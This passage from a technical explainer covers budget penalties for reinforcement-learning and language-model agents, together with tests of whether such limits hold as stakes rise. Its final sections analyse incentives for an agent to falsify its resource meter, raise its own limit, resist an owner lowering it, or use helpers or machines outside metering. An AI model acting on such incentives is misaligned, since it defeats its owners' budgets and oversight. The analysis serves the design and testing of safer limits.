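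A steep penalty strengthens this effect. With the log barrier at μ = 10, underestimating spending by one hour lowers the predicted penalty by about 1 point when the agent has 10 hours of slack, but by much more when it has only 2. Near the limit, differences between predictions can therefore outweigh real differences in the value of the work.

The error can also spread to earlier steps, because a critic usually learns from a target that adds the current step's cost to the critic's own prediction for the next step. If that prediction is too low, so is the target, and the underestimate passes back over many updates.

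Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured this bias in two common algorithms, constrained policy optimization and a learned-multiplier method with damped adjustment. At points throughout training, they compared the critic's predictions with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both critics consistently underestimated the cost in several environments. Gao and colleagues explain that the bias is strongest when the policy is over its limit, where accurate predictions matter most, because these algorithms then act to lower the predicted cost.

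Reusing old data makes the problem worse. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested an off-policy algorithm, which learns from data collected by earlier versions of its policy. Measured against 100 test episodes, its cost estimates were severely low on both example tasks, and the policies exceeded their limits. They explain that errors do more harm in a cost critic than in a reward critic because a reward critic only has to rank actions in the right order, while training compares predicted cost with a fixed limit. If the heat-pump agent averages 102 hours and the critic predicts 98, the algorithm lowers the penalty per hour when it should raise it.

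### Teaching a network a steep penalty

Some designs use a single value network, which predicts all future reward minus all future penalties. The network has to learn the shape of the barrier from examples, and it may have few from the last hour of the budget, since a well-trained agent rarely reaches it.

Suppose the training runs for an inverse barrier with ν = 100 all end with at least 2 hours of slack. The penalty is 33 points at 3 hours and 50 at 2 hours. If the network extends that trend in a straight line, it predicts 67 points at 1 hour, where the true penalty is 100, and 83 at the limit, where the true penalty is infinite. An agent with 10 hours of slack already has a penalty of 10. Because it acts on the network's estimate, it would expect reaching the limit to add only about 73 points, so a reward of 74 would be enough to take it over the limit.

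Collecting examples near the limit creates a different problem, because a single large penalty can dominate a training update. In a batch of 1,000 runs, 999 might finish with 10 hours left and a penalty of 10 points, while one finishes with 36 seconds left and a penalty of 10,000. Networks usually learn by reducing the squared error of their predictions. If the network predicts 10 points for the unusual run, that run adds almost 100 million to the total squared error. The other runs together add about 1,000 if each prediction is off by one point. The update therefore depends almost entirely on one run, and the next batch may contain no such run.

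If the network can't tell in advance which run will be the unusual one, its best single prediction under squared error is 20 points, double the right figure for nearly every run. Training on absolute error makes the updates steadier, but the best prediction is then 10 points, which leaves out the rare penalty. Some costly runs reappeared at the largest penalties Sootla and colleagues used, which is consistent with this explanation.

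To prevent such jumps, programmers often clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range. Suppose the range is −100 to 100 points per step. A job that takes the agent from 10 hours of slack to 6 minutes should add 990 points to the penalty, but clipping reduces this to 100. If the job also earns 500 points in five rewards of 100, clipping leaves those rewards unchanged. The agent then gains 400 points from the job when it should have lost 490.

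Rescaling can weaken the penalty just as much if the program rescales rewards and penalties separately. In the batch of 1,000 runs, the one extreme value gives the penalties a standard deviation of 316 points. Dividing by 316 turns an ordinary 10-point penalty into 0.03. If task rewards have a standard deviation of 10, a 10-point reward becomes 1, so the penalty loses about 97% of its weight relative to the reward. Adding rewards and penalties together before rescaling keeps them in proportion.

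A better design has the network predict hours and the program calculate the penalty from them. Predicted use changes smoothly, so it is easier to learn, and the barrier stays infinite at the limit. LB-SGD has this structure, and in their robot tests Usmanova and colleagues also chose a smooth network so that the estimated costs would meet the method's smoothness assumption. The barrier's slack is then an estimate, so the prediction needs a safety allowance.

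### Cautious critics

Wu and colleagues obtain that allowance from an ensemble, a set of critics that start from different random settings and train on the same data. Their cautious estimate is

mean prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions,

where k sets the degree of caution. If five critics predict 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 hours, the estimate is 10.7 hours with k at 0.5 and 12.8 with k at 2.

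In the example with ten simulations, averaging five critics with independent errors raises the lowest estimate from 6.9 hours to 8.6. Adding one standard deviation brings it to about 10, the correct figure. But critics trained on the same data can share the same error. If all five do, their standard deviation is zero and the lowest estimate stays at 6.9.

An agent that rarely goes over budget gives its critics few examples of overruns, so they may agree with each other and be wrong. This seems to have happened in one of Wu and colleagues' tests, where a robot presses buttons and only occasionally incurs a cost. The cautious estimate was meant to exceed the true cost but did not early in training, which they attribute to having few examples.

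Setting k to zero led to many more violations, and on two tasks the policy never settled within the limit. Large values of k reduced cost but also limited reward. Bigger ensembles generally lowered cost, mostly on the harder task, but each extra critic adds computation to training.

Wu and colleagues add a quadratic term that keeps the policy close to a good solution, to recover some of the lost reward. The agent then collects more data near that solution, the critics come to agree, and the allowance shrinks. This helps someone who wants the best reward within the limit, but k can't provide a permanent reserve, because the reserve disappears as the critics improve.

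They also tested the method, which uses a cautious critic, on an advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, where the bidding policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, the method missed advertisers' targets for return on spending at a rate of 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods, and brought in more than twice as much revenue as any of them.

A simpler fix is to train two critics and use the higher prediction. In the ten-simulation example, this raises the lowest estimate to about 8.7 hours if the errors are independent, which removes a little over half of the bias. Gao and colleagues found that it reduced the underestimation on two navigation tasks but did not eliminate it. They attribute the rest to the remaining correlation between the two networks.

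MICE adds an intrinsic cost, an extra penalty that comes from the algorithm rather than the task. The algorithm stores states where the agent incurred a cost, and the penalty is larger when the current state resembles its ten nearest neighbors in that memory. The algorithm also compares the critic's predictions with costs from recent runs, raising the penalty if the predictions are too low and lowering it if they are too high. On eight simulated tasks, MICE had far fewer violations than the methods it built on, with similar reward, and its critic's bias approached zero.

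When Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a fixed addition of 3, 5 or 15, the policies did worse, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. The benefit therefore seems to come from adding the extra cost where the danger is.

MICE needs some adaptation for a budget because every simulation uses hours, so a memory of all states with a cost would contain almost every state. Gao and colleagues suggest storing states whose expected total cost exceeds a threshold. For the heat-pump agent, these would be states that tend to lead to overruns. The agent has to encounter such states before the memory can help, and searching the memory takes time at every step. The charge also fades by design, because the convergence proof requires it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the published formula multiplies the charge by less than 0.01 at the 500th update, even if the critic still underestimates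 the cost.

Caution reduces reward most when the agent must learn from a fixed set of recorded runs, because it can't collect new data to correct the critic. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, compared seven methods on four simulated running tasks. CPQ, which deliberately overestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions, stayed within the limit on three tasks. On one of those, its reward was below that of the worst recorded run, and on another it was 8% of the way from the worst run to the best. Overestimating cost did not guarantee safety either, since CPQ's cost on the fourth task was almost 15 times the limit.

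Guo and colleagues' method stayed within the limit on all four tasks and got 68% to 88% of the way to the best recorded reward. It combines an ensemble like Wu and colleagues' with a training rule that pushes predicted costs upward. It also keeps the policy close to the behavior in the recorded runs, where the critic has data. Because the method uses all three together, the comparison doesn't show how much the cautious critic contributed.

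### A flatter curve with a wider margin

The designer can also choose a penalty that is less sensitive to errors. Suppose the owner wants 5 of 100 hours left when an hour is worth 3.5 points, and each estimate of the remaining hours has a standard error of one hour. A log barrier needs μ = 17.5 to stop the agent there, and a one-hour error at that point changes the barrier's slope by about 20%. A quadratic penalty of 0.05(c − 60)² above 60 hours of use also stops the agent at 95 hours, but a one-hour error changes its slope by only 0.1 points per hour, or about 3%.

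Because its curve is flatter, the quadratic penalty leaves more of the budget unused than the log barrier does (30 hours against 17.5 when an hour is worth 1 point). The quadratic also stops protecting the limit once an hour is worth more than 4 points, so it suits training only if the designer caps or rescales the reward. For an agent that may earn more per hour, the inverse barrier on metered slack is safer, used with a cautious prediction of the hours still to come and enough runs to keep that prediction accurate.

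## What experiments on budgeted agents show

Researchers have mostly tested log-barrier training on simulated robots, where the limit is on something like collisions. Language-model agents with limits on tokens or tool calls are closer to the heat-pump agent. In October 2026, Lamb and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford published a comparison of ten ways to reward such agents for staying within budget.

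### Ten budget rewards

The experiments used two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent does digital chores by writing code that calls simulated apps. The budget there limited tokens, app calls, or steps (turns by the model). A second benchmark, a grid world called BabyAI, had a budget of turns. Each model was trained on one kind of budget, set at six different sizes. In AppWorld, the sizes ranged from the 1st to the 90th percentile of usage by a model trained only on task success, so some were very tight and others generous.

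The task reward, R, is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each budget reward adjusts R using x, the spend divided by the budget, or y, the overrun divided by the budget, which is zero for runs within budget. Some use the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two use a learned penalty weight, λ, which rises when more than 5% of runs at a given budget size go over budget and falls otherwise.

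The table's third column gives the score of a successful run that goes 50% over budget. The last column gives the average shortfall in success within budget, which is how many percentage points a reward fell behind whichever reward did best at each budget size, averaged over both models and all four kinds of budget.

| Reward | Score | Success at 50% over | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | R − ½ min(y, 1), minus λ if over budget (λ at most ½) | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2.92 |
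| Gate | R within budget, 0 over it | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, x/2) | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2y) | 0.54 | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(x − 1)) | 0.27 | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | R × e^(−2y) | 0.37 | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | R within budget, −1 over it | −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | R, minus λ if over budget (λ at most 1) | 0 to 1 | 7.46 |
| Trunc | R, with the run cut off at the budget | cannot happen | 7.56 |
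| Linear-Mag | R − ½ min(y, 1) | 0.75 | 14.01 |

Before this training, the 9B model completed 37% of AppWorld tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the 4B model completed 19%. Training with the better rewards raised these rates considerably and changed how the agents worked as well as when they stopped. 9B models trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 app calls per step when they had 10 steps, compared with about 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. A model trained on task success alone made about one call per step whatever its budget, although its prompt included the same advice to combine calls.

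How the rewards rank depends on what the owner wants. Sigmoid-Gate had the highest success within budget at 20% of the budget sizes, more than any other reward. Gate-Neg generally had the best compliance without a cut-off, but its shortfall was almost twice Gate's. No reward produced perfect compliance in every setting, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cut-off.

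Most of these results come from a single training run per reward and setting. Retraining the 9B model on step budgets with two more random seeds produced Linear-Mag versions that differed by about ten points at intermediate budgets. Sigmoid-Gate varied by only a few points and generally stayed ahead of Linear-Mag. So Linear-Mag's last place is fairly believable, but the order of the top six rewards, which are within 1.4 points of each other, could easily change with another seed.

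### What the training algorithm can learn from

The algorithm makes eight attempts at the same task with the same budget, then reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight go over budget and fail, Gate gives each 0 and Gate-Neg gives each −1, so the model learns nothing from that group under either method. Under Linear-Mag the scores still differ, because an attempt 10% over budget loses 0.05 points and one 80% over loses 0.4. This is the reason for combining a penalty on every overrun with one based on its size, as Dual does.

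Rate, which used only the adjustable overrun penalty, did much worse. The penalty may also have risen too slowly. For the 9B model, each update raises it by 0.06 times the amount by which the overrun rate exceeds 5%. If half of all runs go over budget, the penalty takes about 37 of the 120 training updates to reach its maximum. Until then, a run that succeeds over budget still scores better than one that fails within budget.

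Linear-Mag still gives half a point to a success that uses twice the budget or more, but nothing to a failure within budget. A model that can only solve a task by exceeding the budget therefore learns to exceed it. Sigmoid-Gate and Exp-Mag also give successful overruns a positive score, but that score approaches zero as the overrun grows.

Trunc and Gate both reward only success within budget. Trunc ends a run when it reaches the limit, so the model never practices beyond that point. Gate lets the run finish but scores it zero, and discourages the actions that led to the overrun whenever another attempt in the group succeeded within budget. Gate's shortfall was less than half of Trunc's, so a designer who will use a cut-off in deployment may do better to train without one, provided the extra resource use is acceptable.

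Gate and Gate-Neg had fairly small overruns, even though a flat penalty gives an agent no reason to keep an overrun small. This is probably because an agent that tries to finish within budget and fails tends to miss by only a little.

Linear-Cost and Sigmoid start penalizing resource use before the limit, and Sigmoid is the only one of the ten rewards whose slope increases all the way up to it. Neither did better than Gate, but the shortfalls don't count unused budget as a benefit, so they don't show which reward would leave a margin.

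### A success is always worth one point

Lamb and colleagues kept the value of success fixed, so they didn't test any of the ten rewards at higher stakes. All ten are finite, so the comparison doesn't include a barrier penalty.

The formulas for Linear-Mag, Dual and Rate would favor overruns at higher stakes. If success were worth 10 points and the penalties stayed the same, a success at 50% over budget would score 9.75 under Linear-Mag, at least 9.25 under Dual and at least 9 under Rate, while giving up within budget would score 0. Lamb and colleagues capped the price in Dual and Rate so that a successful overrun never scores less than a failure within budget, even when success is worth one point.

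Gate scores every overrun 0 and Gate-Neg scores it −1, however valuable the completed task. High stakes can still make it worth risking an overrun. Suppose an agent near its limit has a 20% chance of succeeding within budget and an 80% chance of going over. Under Gate-Neg, if success is worth 1 point, continuing has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the agent should stop. If success is worth 10 points, the expected score is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so an agent that maximizes its expected score continues and goes over budget 80% of the time. Under Gate, the agent should continue whatever success is worth, because an overrun scores no worse than stopping.

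### The penalties in DAPO, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash

Several of the ten rewards adapt penalties that developers already use. DAPO, an open-source system for training language models by reinforcement learning, gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. As Lamb and colleagues describe it, DAPO subtracts nothing until an answer comes within a set distance of the maximum length. The penalty then rises linearly to 1 point at the maximum and stays at 1 point beyond it. A correct answer of maximum length therefore scores 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

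Linear-Mag shifts DAPO's linear penalty so that it starts at the budget and reaches its full size at twice the budget. DAPO's own penalty reaches its full size by the time an answer reaches the maximum length, so Linear-Mag's poor result is weak evidence against DAPO's version.

The developers of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, trained a separate expert for each level of effort with a step-shaped penalty, then distilled the experts into a single model. Gate-Neg is based on that penalty. Lamb and colleagues adapted Linear-Cost from the linear penalty of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another Chinese model. By their account, all three developers chose step or linear penalties, none of which goes to infinity at the limit.

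### A hard limit against a soft penalty

Mguni and colleagues tested more directly whether a penalty can replace a hard limit. Their agent controlled insulin for one simulated patient over 24 hours, divided into 288 steps, and had a budget of 40 interventions. In one version, the agent could see its remaining budget, and the software blocked any action that would exceed it. In the other, the software subtracted 0.1 points per unit of budget used instead of blocking actions.

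The agent with the penalty averaged 82.6 interventions per day. The number was even higher early in training, at 126, and never fell to 40. The agent kept the patient's glucose in the target range 96.7% of the time, compared with 91.0% for the agent with the hard limit.

The figure of 82.6 probably exaggerates the overrun, because it counts fast-acting and long-acting insulin separately even when the agent gives both in the same step. Another agent in the same experiment recorded 43.4 interventions without breaking the limit of 40, which suggests that the limit applies to steps rather than to individual interventions. But the agent with the penalty gave long-acting insulin in 52.8 steps on average, so it exceeded the limit by either count.

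This looks like an override, but the rewards make that less certain. The total score was −29.0 for the agent with the penalty and −28.3 for the agent with the limit, so the extra interventions improved glucose control without improving the score. The agent with the penalty also had no information about its remaining budget, which could have contributed to the overrun. With one training run and one penalty size, the experiment can't separate these explanations or rule out that a larger penalty would have brought use down to 40. It does show that use can end up far above the intended limit even when the penalty looks reasonable, and that a designer might not notice if the agent is otherwise doing well.

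### Learning to stop too soon

A penalty can also make an agent use too little of its budget. If an agent loses points for going over budget but not for giving up, it can protect its score by abandoning hard tasks early. Lamb and colleagues suggest that this kind of hesitation near the limit explains why Gate-Neg had good compliance but completed fewer tasks than Gate.

Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, tested a remedy. They trained a small controller model to guide a larger one through a problem. At each step, the controller sees how much of the token budget is left and chooses what the larger model should do next, such as plan, check its work or conclude. If b is the fraction of the budget left at the end, which is negative after an overrun, the controller's reward is

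1 + 0.5 × min(b, 0) for a correct answer, and −0.5 × |b| for a wrong one.

A correct answer loses points only for going over budget. A wrong answer also loses points for stopping early, so giving up with 60% of the budget left scores −0.3. Going over or stopping short by up to 10% of the budget carries no penalty.

They then retrained the controller without the penalty for stopping early and compared the two versions on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the average number of tokens used, including the controller's own.

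| Token budget | With the charge | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,499 | 29.3% (3,366) | 31.3% (3,033) |
| 4,998 | 42.7% (5,451) | 38.0% (4,549) |
| 7,498 | 51.3% (6,711) | 42.7% (5,463) |
| 9,997 | 60.0% (8,200) | 46.7% (5,550) |
| 12,497 | 58.0% (10,012) | 42.0% (5,814) |

Without the penalty, token use hardly rose once the budget passed 7,500 tokens, and accuracy at the largest budget was 16 points lower. At the smallest budget the penalty made little difference, because there were few tokens to leave unused. The test covers only one set of problems and one larger model, but the results are what one would expect if the argument is correct.

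The remedy has a drawback for owners who want a margin. An agent that can't solve a problem now scores best by using nearly the whole budget, even if it realizes early that it can't succeed. The heat-pump agent, for example, would run simulations with no prospect of a better design. If the owner wants 20 hours kept in reserve, the penalty for stopping early should apply only to unused hours beyond those 20.

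A learned penalty can cause the same problem. In a stock-control test by Mguni and colleagues, agents decided when to reorder goods under a hard limit on orders. Agents trained with a standard algorithm met 98.6% of demand. When the researchers kept the hard limit and added a learned penalty on proposed orders, the agents ordered about 40% less and met only 61.5% of demand on average. Results varied a lot, and one of the five agents trained with the penalty did about as well as those trained without it. The hard limit already prevented overspending, so the penalty discouraged ordering without adding any protection.

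In the insulin test, agents with a learned penalty gave far too little insulin and kept glucose in range only 11% of the time. The same algorithm without the penalty managed only 13%, so the failure probably has more to do with slow learning than with the penalty.

### Comparing predicted cost with the remaining budget

A gentler approach is to leave an agent alone while its plans fit the budget and discourage it only when they don't. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to agents that adapt to a new task from the record of their earlier attempts, with no further training. Before each action, a set of cost critics predicts how much of the budget each option would eventually use, and the method takes the highest prediction. With slack s and predicted cost Q, it multiplies the option's probability by

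exp(−max(0, Q − s)).

If the heat-pump agent has 10 hours left, the program leaves the probability of an option predicted to need 9 hours unchanged. It multiplies the probability of an option predicted to need 12 hours by 0.14, and of one predicted to need 15 hours by 0.007. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

This formula includes the agent's own preferences but not the reward. If the agent chose the 12-hour option 99% of the time and the 9-hour option 1% of the time before the adjustment, it still chooses the 12-hour option 93% of the time afterward. An agent that has learned to pursue large prizes may have preferences this strong. The formula also depends on units, since measuring the same two-hour excess in minutes would reduce the probability of choosing the 12-hour option almost to zero.

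Kwon and colleagues prove that the predicted margin at the next step is at least the current margin minus the critic's error and a term for errors in predicting the next state. Because this guarantee depends on how accurate the predictions are, they treat the margin as a warning signal. They also tried a stricter version that removes options predicted to exceed the budget, and it performed similarly in most environments. When every option is predicted to exceed the budget, that version picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

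The method was tested on five benchmarks against an agent that had learned to respect budgets in training but had no check on individual actions. After a short period of adaptation, the check increased reward on four benchmarks, and average cost was the same or lower on all five. The method kept average cost within budget at most of the budget levels tested. The exceptions were mainly budgets close to zero, where even a small cost is too much. These are good results for a check that needs no retraining, but they measure average cost, not the cost of individual runs.

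### Bounded goals over a hundred steps

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models pursue bounded and homeostatic goals sensibly when they receive rewards as text. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple tasks. Each model did each task ten times, with 100 steps per run. The models saw the full history of their actions and rewards, with a separate reward for each objective.

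In one task, the model has to keep a quantity near a target. At each step it can add to the quantity, which also changes at random by between −5 and +3. The model earns 1 point per unit added, but when the quantity is more than 10 units from the target, the model loses 10 points per step for every unit of distance. At 20 units above the target, adding 5 more earns 5 points and raises the loss from 200 points per step to 250. The model can't remove units, so it has to wait for the random changes to lower the quantity, which they do by an average of one unit per step.

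A second version has two such quantities. A third task gives diminishing returns on two goals and penalizes neglecting either one. In a fourth, the agent harvests a resource that grows back.

Some runs went well throughout. In many others, the models acted sensibly for tens of steps and then began to increase one quantity without limit, ignore one of the goals or repeat the same pattern of actions. Both models could wait when they had one quantity to control, but had trouble waiting when they had two. GPT-4o mini also made the opposite mistake in the harvesting task by letting the resource grow to its maximum and then taking too little.

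These failures differ from overrides because the models lost points by them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose designed the tasks so that the desired behavior earns the most points. A larger penalty might not have helped, because the models were already ignoring large ones. One possible cause is that a model tends to copy its own earlier actions, so a few large additions in a row lead to more.

The results are a poor guide to how often a current model would fail, because both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, and because the researchers identified many of the failures by reading the logs. The results are more useful as a warning that tests can be too short. The AppWorld runs in the comparison by Lamb and colleagues ended after at most 40 or 50 turns, so a model that starts to drift only after that would have passed. Budget tests for an agent that will work for hundreds of steps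 should run for at least as many.

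## Testing whether the penalty holds when stakes rise

Lamb and colleagues always made a success worth one point, so their comparison provides little evidence about how the heat-pump agent would behave when far more is at stake. A reviewer has to test that directly and should start with the simplest test, because it could reveal a mistake that can make the later results meaningless.

The reviewer should fix every setting before the first run. For example, *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which describes a defense against attacks that make language-model agents waste resources, set its overall token cap using separate validation tasks and kept it unchanged throughout the final tests. A gateway also limits each run to 100 model calls and 400 tool calls, and an outer deadline ends the run after 35 minutes. If the reviewer changes μ after seeing the results, they should test the new value in new runs.

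If the cut-off ends every run at 100 hours, the tests can't show whether the agent would have gone over. Lamb and colleagues make this point about models trained with a cut-off, whose compliance in training is no evidence that they have learned to stop without one. For most tests, the cut-off should therefore be well above the agent's stated limit, say at 1,500 hours. Stand-in jobs that add hours to the meter without running a simulation make this affordable.

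### Multiplying the reward

The first test multiplies the task reward by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and leaves the penalty unchanged. The reviewer records the slack when the agent stops and plots it against the stakes, with both axes on log scales. For a log barrier, the stopping rule s = μ/G becomes

log s = log μ − log G,

which is a straight line with a slope of −1. An inverse barrier gives a slope of −1/2, and a penalty proportional to 1/s^k gives −1/(k + 1). Under a CBF, the minimum slack after a given number of steps should be a flat line.

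An agent under a finite penalty will cross the limit if the stakes rise far enough, but the penalty can look safe over most of the range. With a 100-hour limit and a penalty of 0.5(c − 80)² above 80 hours, the agent stops with 19 hours left when an hour is worth 1 point and 10 hours left when it is worth 10, but goes 80 hours over when it is worth 100. A relaxed log barrier can look like a true one over an even wider range. With μ = 10 and the quadratic part starting at six minutes of slack, the first three points on a log-log plot of slack against the value of an hour lie exactly on a line with slope −1. At the fourth, where an hour is worth 1,000 points, the agent is 48 minutes over the limit. Negative slack has no logarithm, so a plotting program may drop the overruns without warning, and the reviewer should mark them separately.

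If the barrier is at 94 hours and the real limit is at 100, the reviewer needs to plot the distance to each. The distance to 94 hours shows whether the formula works as designed. The distance to 100 shows how many hours the owner has left, and it should level off at six.

A flat line where the formula predicts a slope is also a warning. The program may have multiplied the penalty along with the reward, or a later step may have rescaled both. Clipping can cancel the increase too. The reviewer should check the reward that reaches the agent's planner, not just the number in the settings file.

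When the task reward rises, a planner responds at once, but a policy learned in advance doesn't. Testing such a policy requires training a separate copy at each reward level, or training one agent on tasks of varying value and showing it the value each time. Telling a language model that its task is now worth a thousand times as much mainly tests how it responds to being told so.

### Random charges and biased predictions

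The second test adds random charges and repeats the four reward levels. Some charges should be delays with a known maximum, some should be delays that are occasionally very long, and some should arrive after the agent has stopped its own jobs. With delays of up to ten hours, an agent with a barrier penalty should plan for at least ten hours of slack, however high the stakes are. With unbounded delays, a pure barrier may make the agent refuse to start, so the reviewer has to record completed work as well as overruns.

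With a finite penalty, the overrun rate rises with the stakes. Suppose each overrun carries a flat penalty of F points and the final delay follows an exponential distribution with an average of one hour. If the agent plans for s hours of slack, its chance of an overrun is e^(−s). It reduces s until the gain from another hour equals the extra expected penalty, G = F·e^(−s), so

overrun rate = G/F.

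With F at a million points, the agent exceeds the limit in one run in a million when an hour is worth 1 point, but in one run in a thousand when an hour is worth 1,000 points. A test at ordinary stakes would almost certainly miss this increase.

The third test subtracts a known number of hours from the cost critic's predictions. Suppose the critic underestimates the last job by b hours, and the agent finds out only when the job ends. Under a log barrier, the agent aims for a slack of μ/G but ends with μ/G − b, so overruns begin at

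G = μ/b.

With a logarithmic barrier of μ = 10 and a bias b of two hours, the agent overruns the limit once extra work is worth more than μ/b, or 5 points per hour. For an inverse barrier with ν = 100, the threshold is ν/b², or 25 points per hour. A bias that does no harm in ordinary runs can therefore cause an overrun in every valuable one, so the reviewer has to vary bias and stakes together.

The biases should be at least as large as the worst recorded error, because agents tend to pick the jobs whose resource use the critic has underestimated. In Khan's example of such errors, the token estimator for Anthropic's models had a safety factor of 2, and the worst undercount in testing was a factor of 1.88. The safety factor was just large enough, and only a test with difficult inputs could have shown how little room it left.

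### Large purchases and helpers

In the fourth test, the reviewer offers jobs that the agent can't divide. With 20 hours left, the reviewer might offer one job that takes 19.5 hours and another that takes 20.5, first with a small prize and then with a large one. An agent with a barrier penalty may accept the shorter job and finish with only half an hour left. A control barrier function (CBF) may block that job even when it is worth more than all the agent's other work. The reviewer should also offer the 20.5-hour job in ten pieces, in case the software checks each piece but not the total.

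With prizes, the lowest slack the agent will accept under an inverse barrier is about ν/P for a large prize P, so the plot's slope is −1 instead of −1/2. Under a log barrier with μ = 10, every extra 23 points cuts that lowest slack to a tenth, and the line curves steeply downward. The reviewer has to offer jobs of many lengths to see either pattern, since the agent uses only the hours that a prize requires.

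If the agent can start helpers, the test should have several of them request hours at the same moment. Two helpers might each see ten hours left and each start an eight-hour job, using 16 hours between them. Khan found this kind of race in 11 cataloged incidents and reproduced it. An uncoordinated version went over budget in all 30 runs, while three more careful versions never did, including a simple counter that locked during each update. With a single agent, a four-line counter worked as well as Khan's whole library, so a test without helpers would not have shown the difference.

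### How many runs are enough

A series of runs without an overrun doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without an overrun is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 300 runs produce no overruns, the true overrun rate could still be as high as about 1%. One overrun raises that upper limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the reviewer needs about 30,000 runs without an overrun.

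Khan's main independent test had 160 runs, with varying randomness in the models' output, and none broke the cap. By this formula, the true overrun rate could still be as high as 1.9%. Khan also ran 2,628 simulated trials without an overrun, but presents them as a check on the arithmetic and not as independent observations.

The reviewer shouldn't pool results from different stakes. Dividing 300 runs equally among the four levels gives each level 75, and even if none of the runs at the highest level fails, the failure rate there could still be as high as 3.9%. Most of the runs should go to the levels where the formulas predict trouble. Runs can also start at 80 or 90 hours of use, as long as the reviewer includes some full-length runs to catch problems that develop slowly.

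The overrun rate doesn't show how large the overruns are, so the reviewer should also report the lowest slack, the largest overrun and the average of the worst 5% of runs. After 300 test runs, the next run has only about a 1 in 301 chance of being worse than all of them, provided the agent behaves the same way when the stakes are real.

### What one more hour of budget is worth

An agent can pass all of these tests and still have a strong incentive to get around its limit. With a log barrier, its score after c hours is Gc + μ ln(B − c). The agent stops at c = B − μ/G, where the score is

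GB − μ + μ ln(μ/G).

Only the first term contains B, so one more hour of budget is worth exactly G points to the agent, the same shadow price as under a hard limit. At the point where the agent stops, the penalty cancels the reward for another hour of work within the old limit. If the limit rises by an hour, the agent can do that work and keep the same slack, so it gains the full G.

The result is the same for any penalty that depends only on slack, as long as each hour of work has the same value. The best slack then doesn't depend on the limit B, so the agent works one more hour for every hour added to the limit. This holds for any μ, and for an inverse barrier as well as a log barrier. Under a control barrier function (CBF) that releases a tenth of the slack per step, an agent that always uses its full allowance gains 0.88G over 20 steps when the limit rises by an hour.

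The penalty gives the agent as much incentive to manipulate what counts as spending as it had to overspend. Making the meter read an hour too low is worth G, the value of an extra hour, because it has the same effect as raising the limit by an hour. Using a machine that the meter doesn't cover for an hour is also worth G. If G is 1,000 points, the agent can gain 1,000 points in either way, even if its measured slack looks healthy.

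Whether an agent acts on this incentive depends on what it can do, what it expects to happen if it tries, and whether it calculates rewards this way. A policy trained with a penalty may never evaluate the option of changing its limit.

### Reward tampering and helpers

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyzes these incentives with causal diagrams. Under its definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if the agent can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. The paper distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with the function's inputs. The heat-pump agent could do the first by raising B and the second by falsifying the meter. Using an uncounted machine is neither, because the reward function and its inputs still work as built, so a design that prevents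 tampering can still let the agent use one.

One of their solutions is for the agent to judge every future plan by its current reward function. Suppose the agent considers raising its limit from 100 hours to 110 and then using 105. The current function still scores this plan as a five-hour overrun, so the agent gains nothing by raising the limit. However, if the agent also takes into account that a changed reward function would change its later behavior, it may want to preserve the current function and could resist an owner who tries to lower the limit to 80. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, an agent that ignores this effect has no such incentive.

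To handle false inputs, Everitt and colleagues discuss basing the reward on what the agent believes instead of on a sensor reading. An agent that has altered its meter still believes it has used 105 hours. But this approach requires interpreting the agent's beliefs correctly, which is hard when they are spread across a neural network. The results are theoretical, illustrated with small grid worlds, and practical algorithms are left to later work.

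Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a related problem with impact penalties, which discourage an agent from changing its surroundings or gaining power over them. Some of these penalties depend on what the agent itself could do. In several of the post's examples, the agent can build a helper to do what the agent would have been penalized for doing. The agent often has to give up some control over the helper, because the penalty would otherwise count the helper's abilities as the agent's own.

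A penalty on the hours that one agent uses could fail in the same way if its helpers' hours don't count. This should be easier to fix for a budget than for an impact penalty, which has to recognize helpers in order to cover them. In his comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong calls recognizing them an unsolved problem that may have no solution. A meter on the servers counts every hour used there, whoever uses it, but it misses a helper that runs on someone else's servers.

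### Cases from 2025 and 2026

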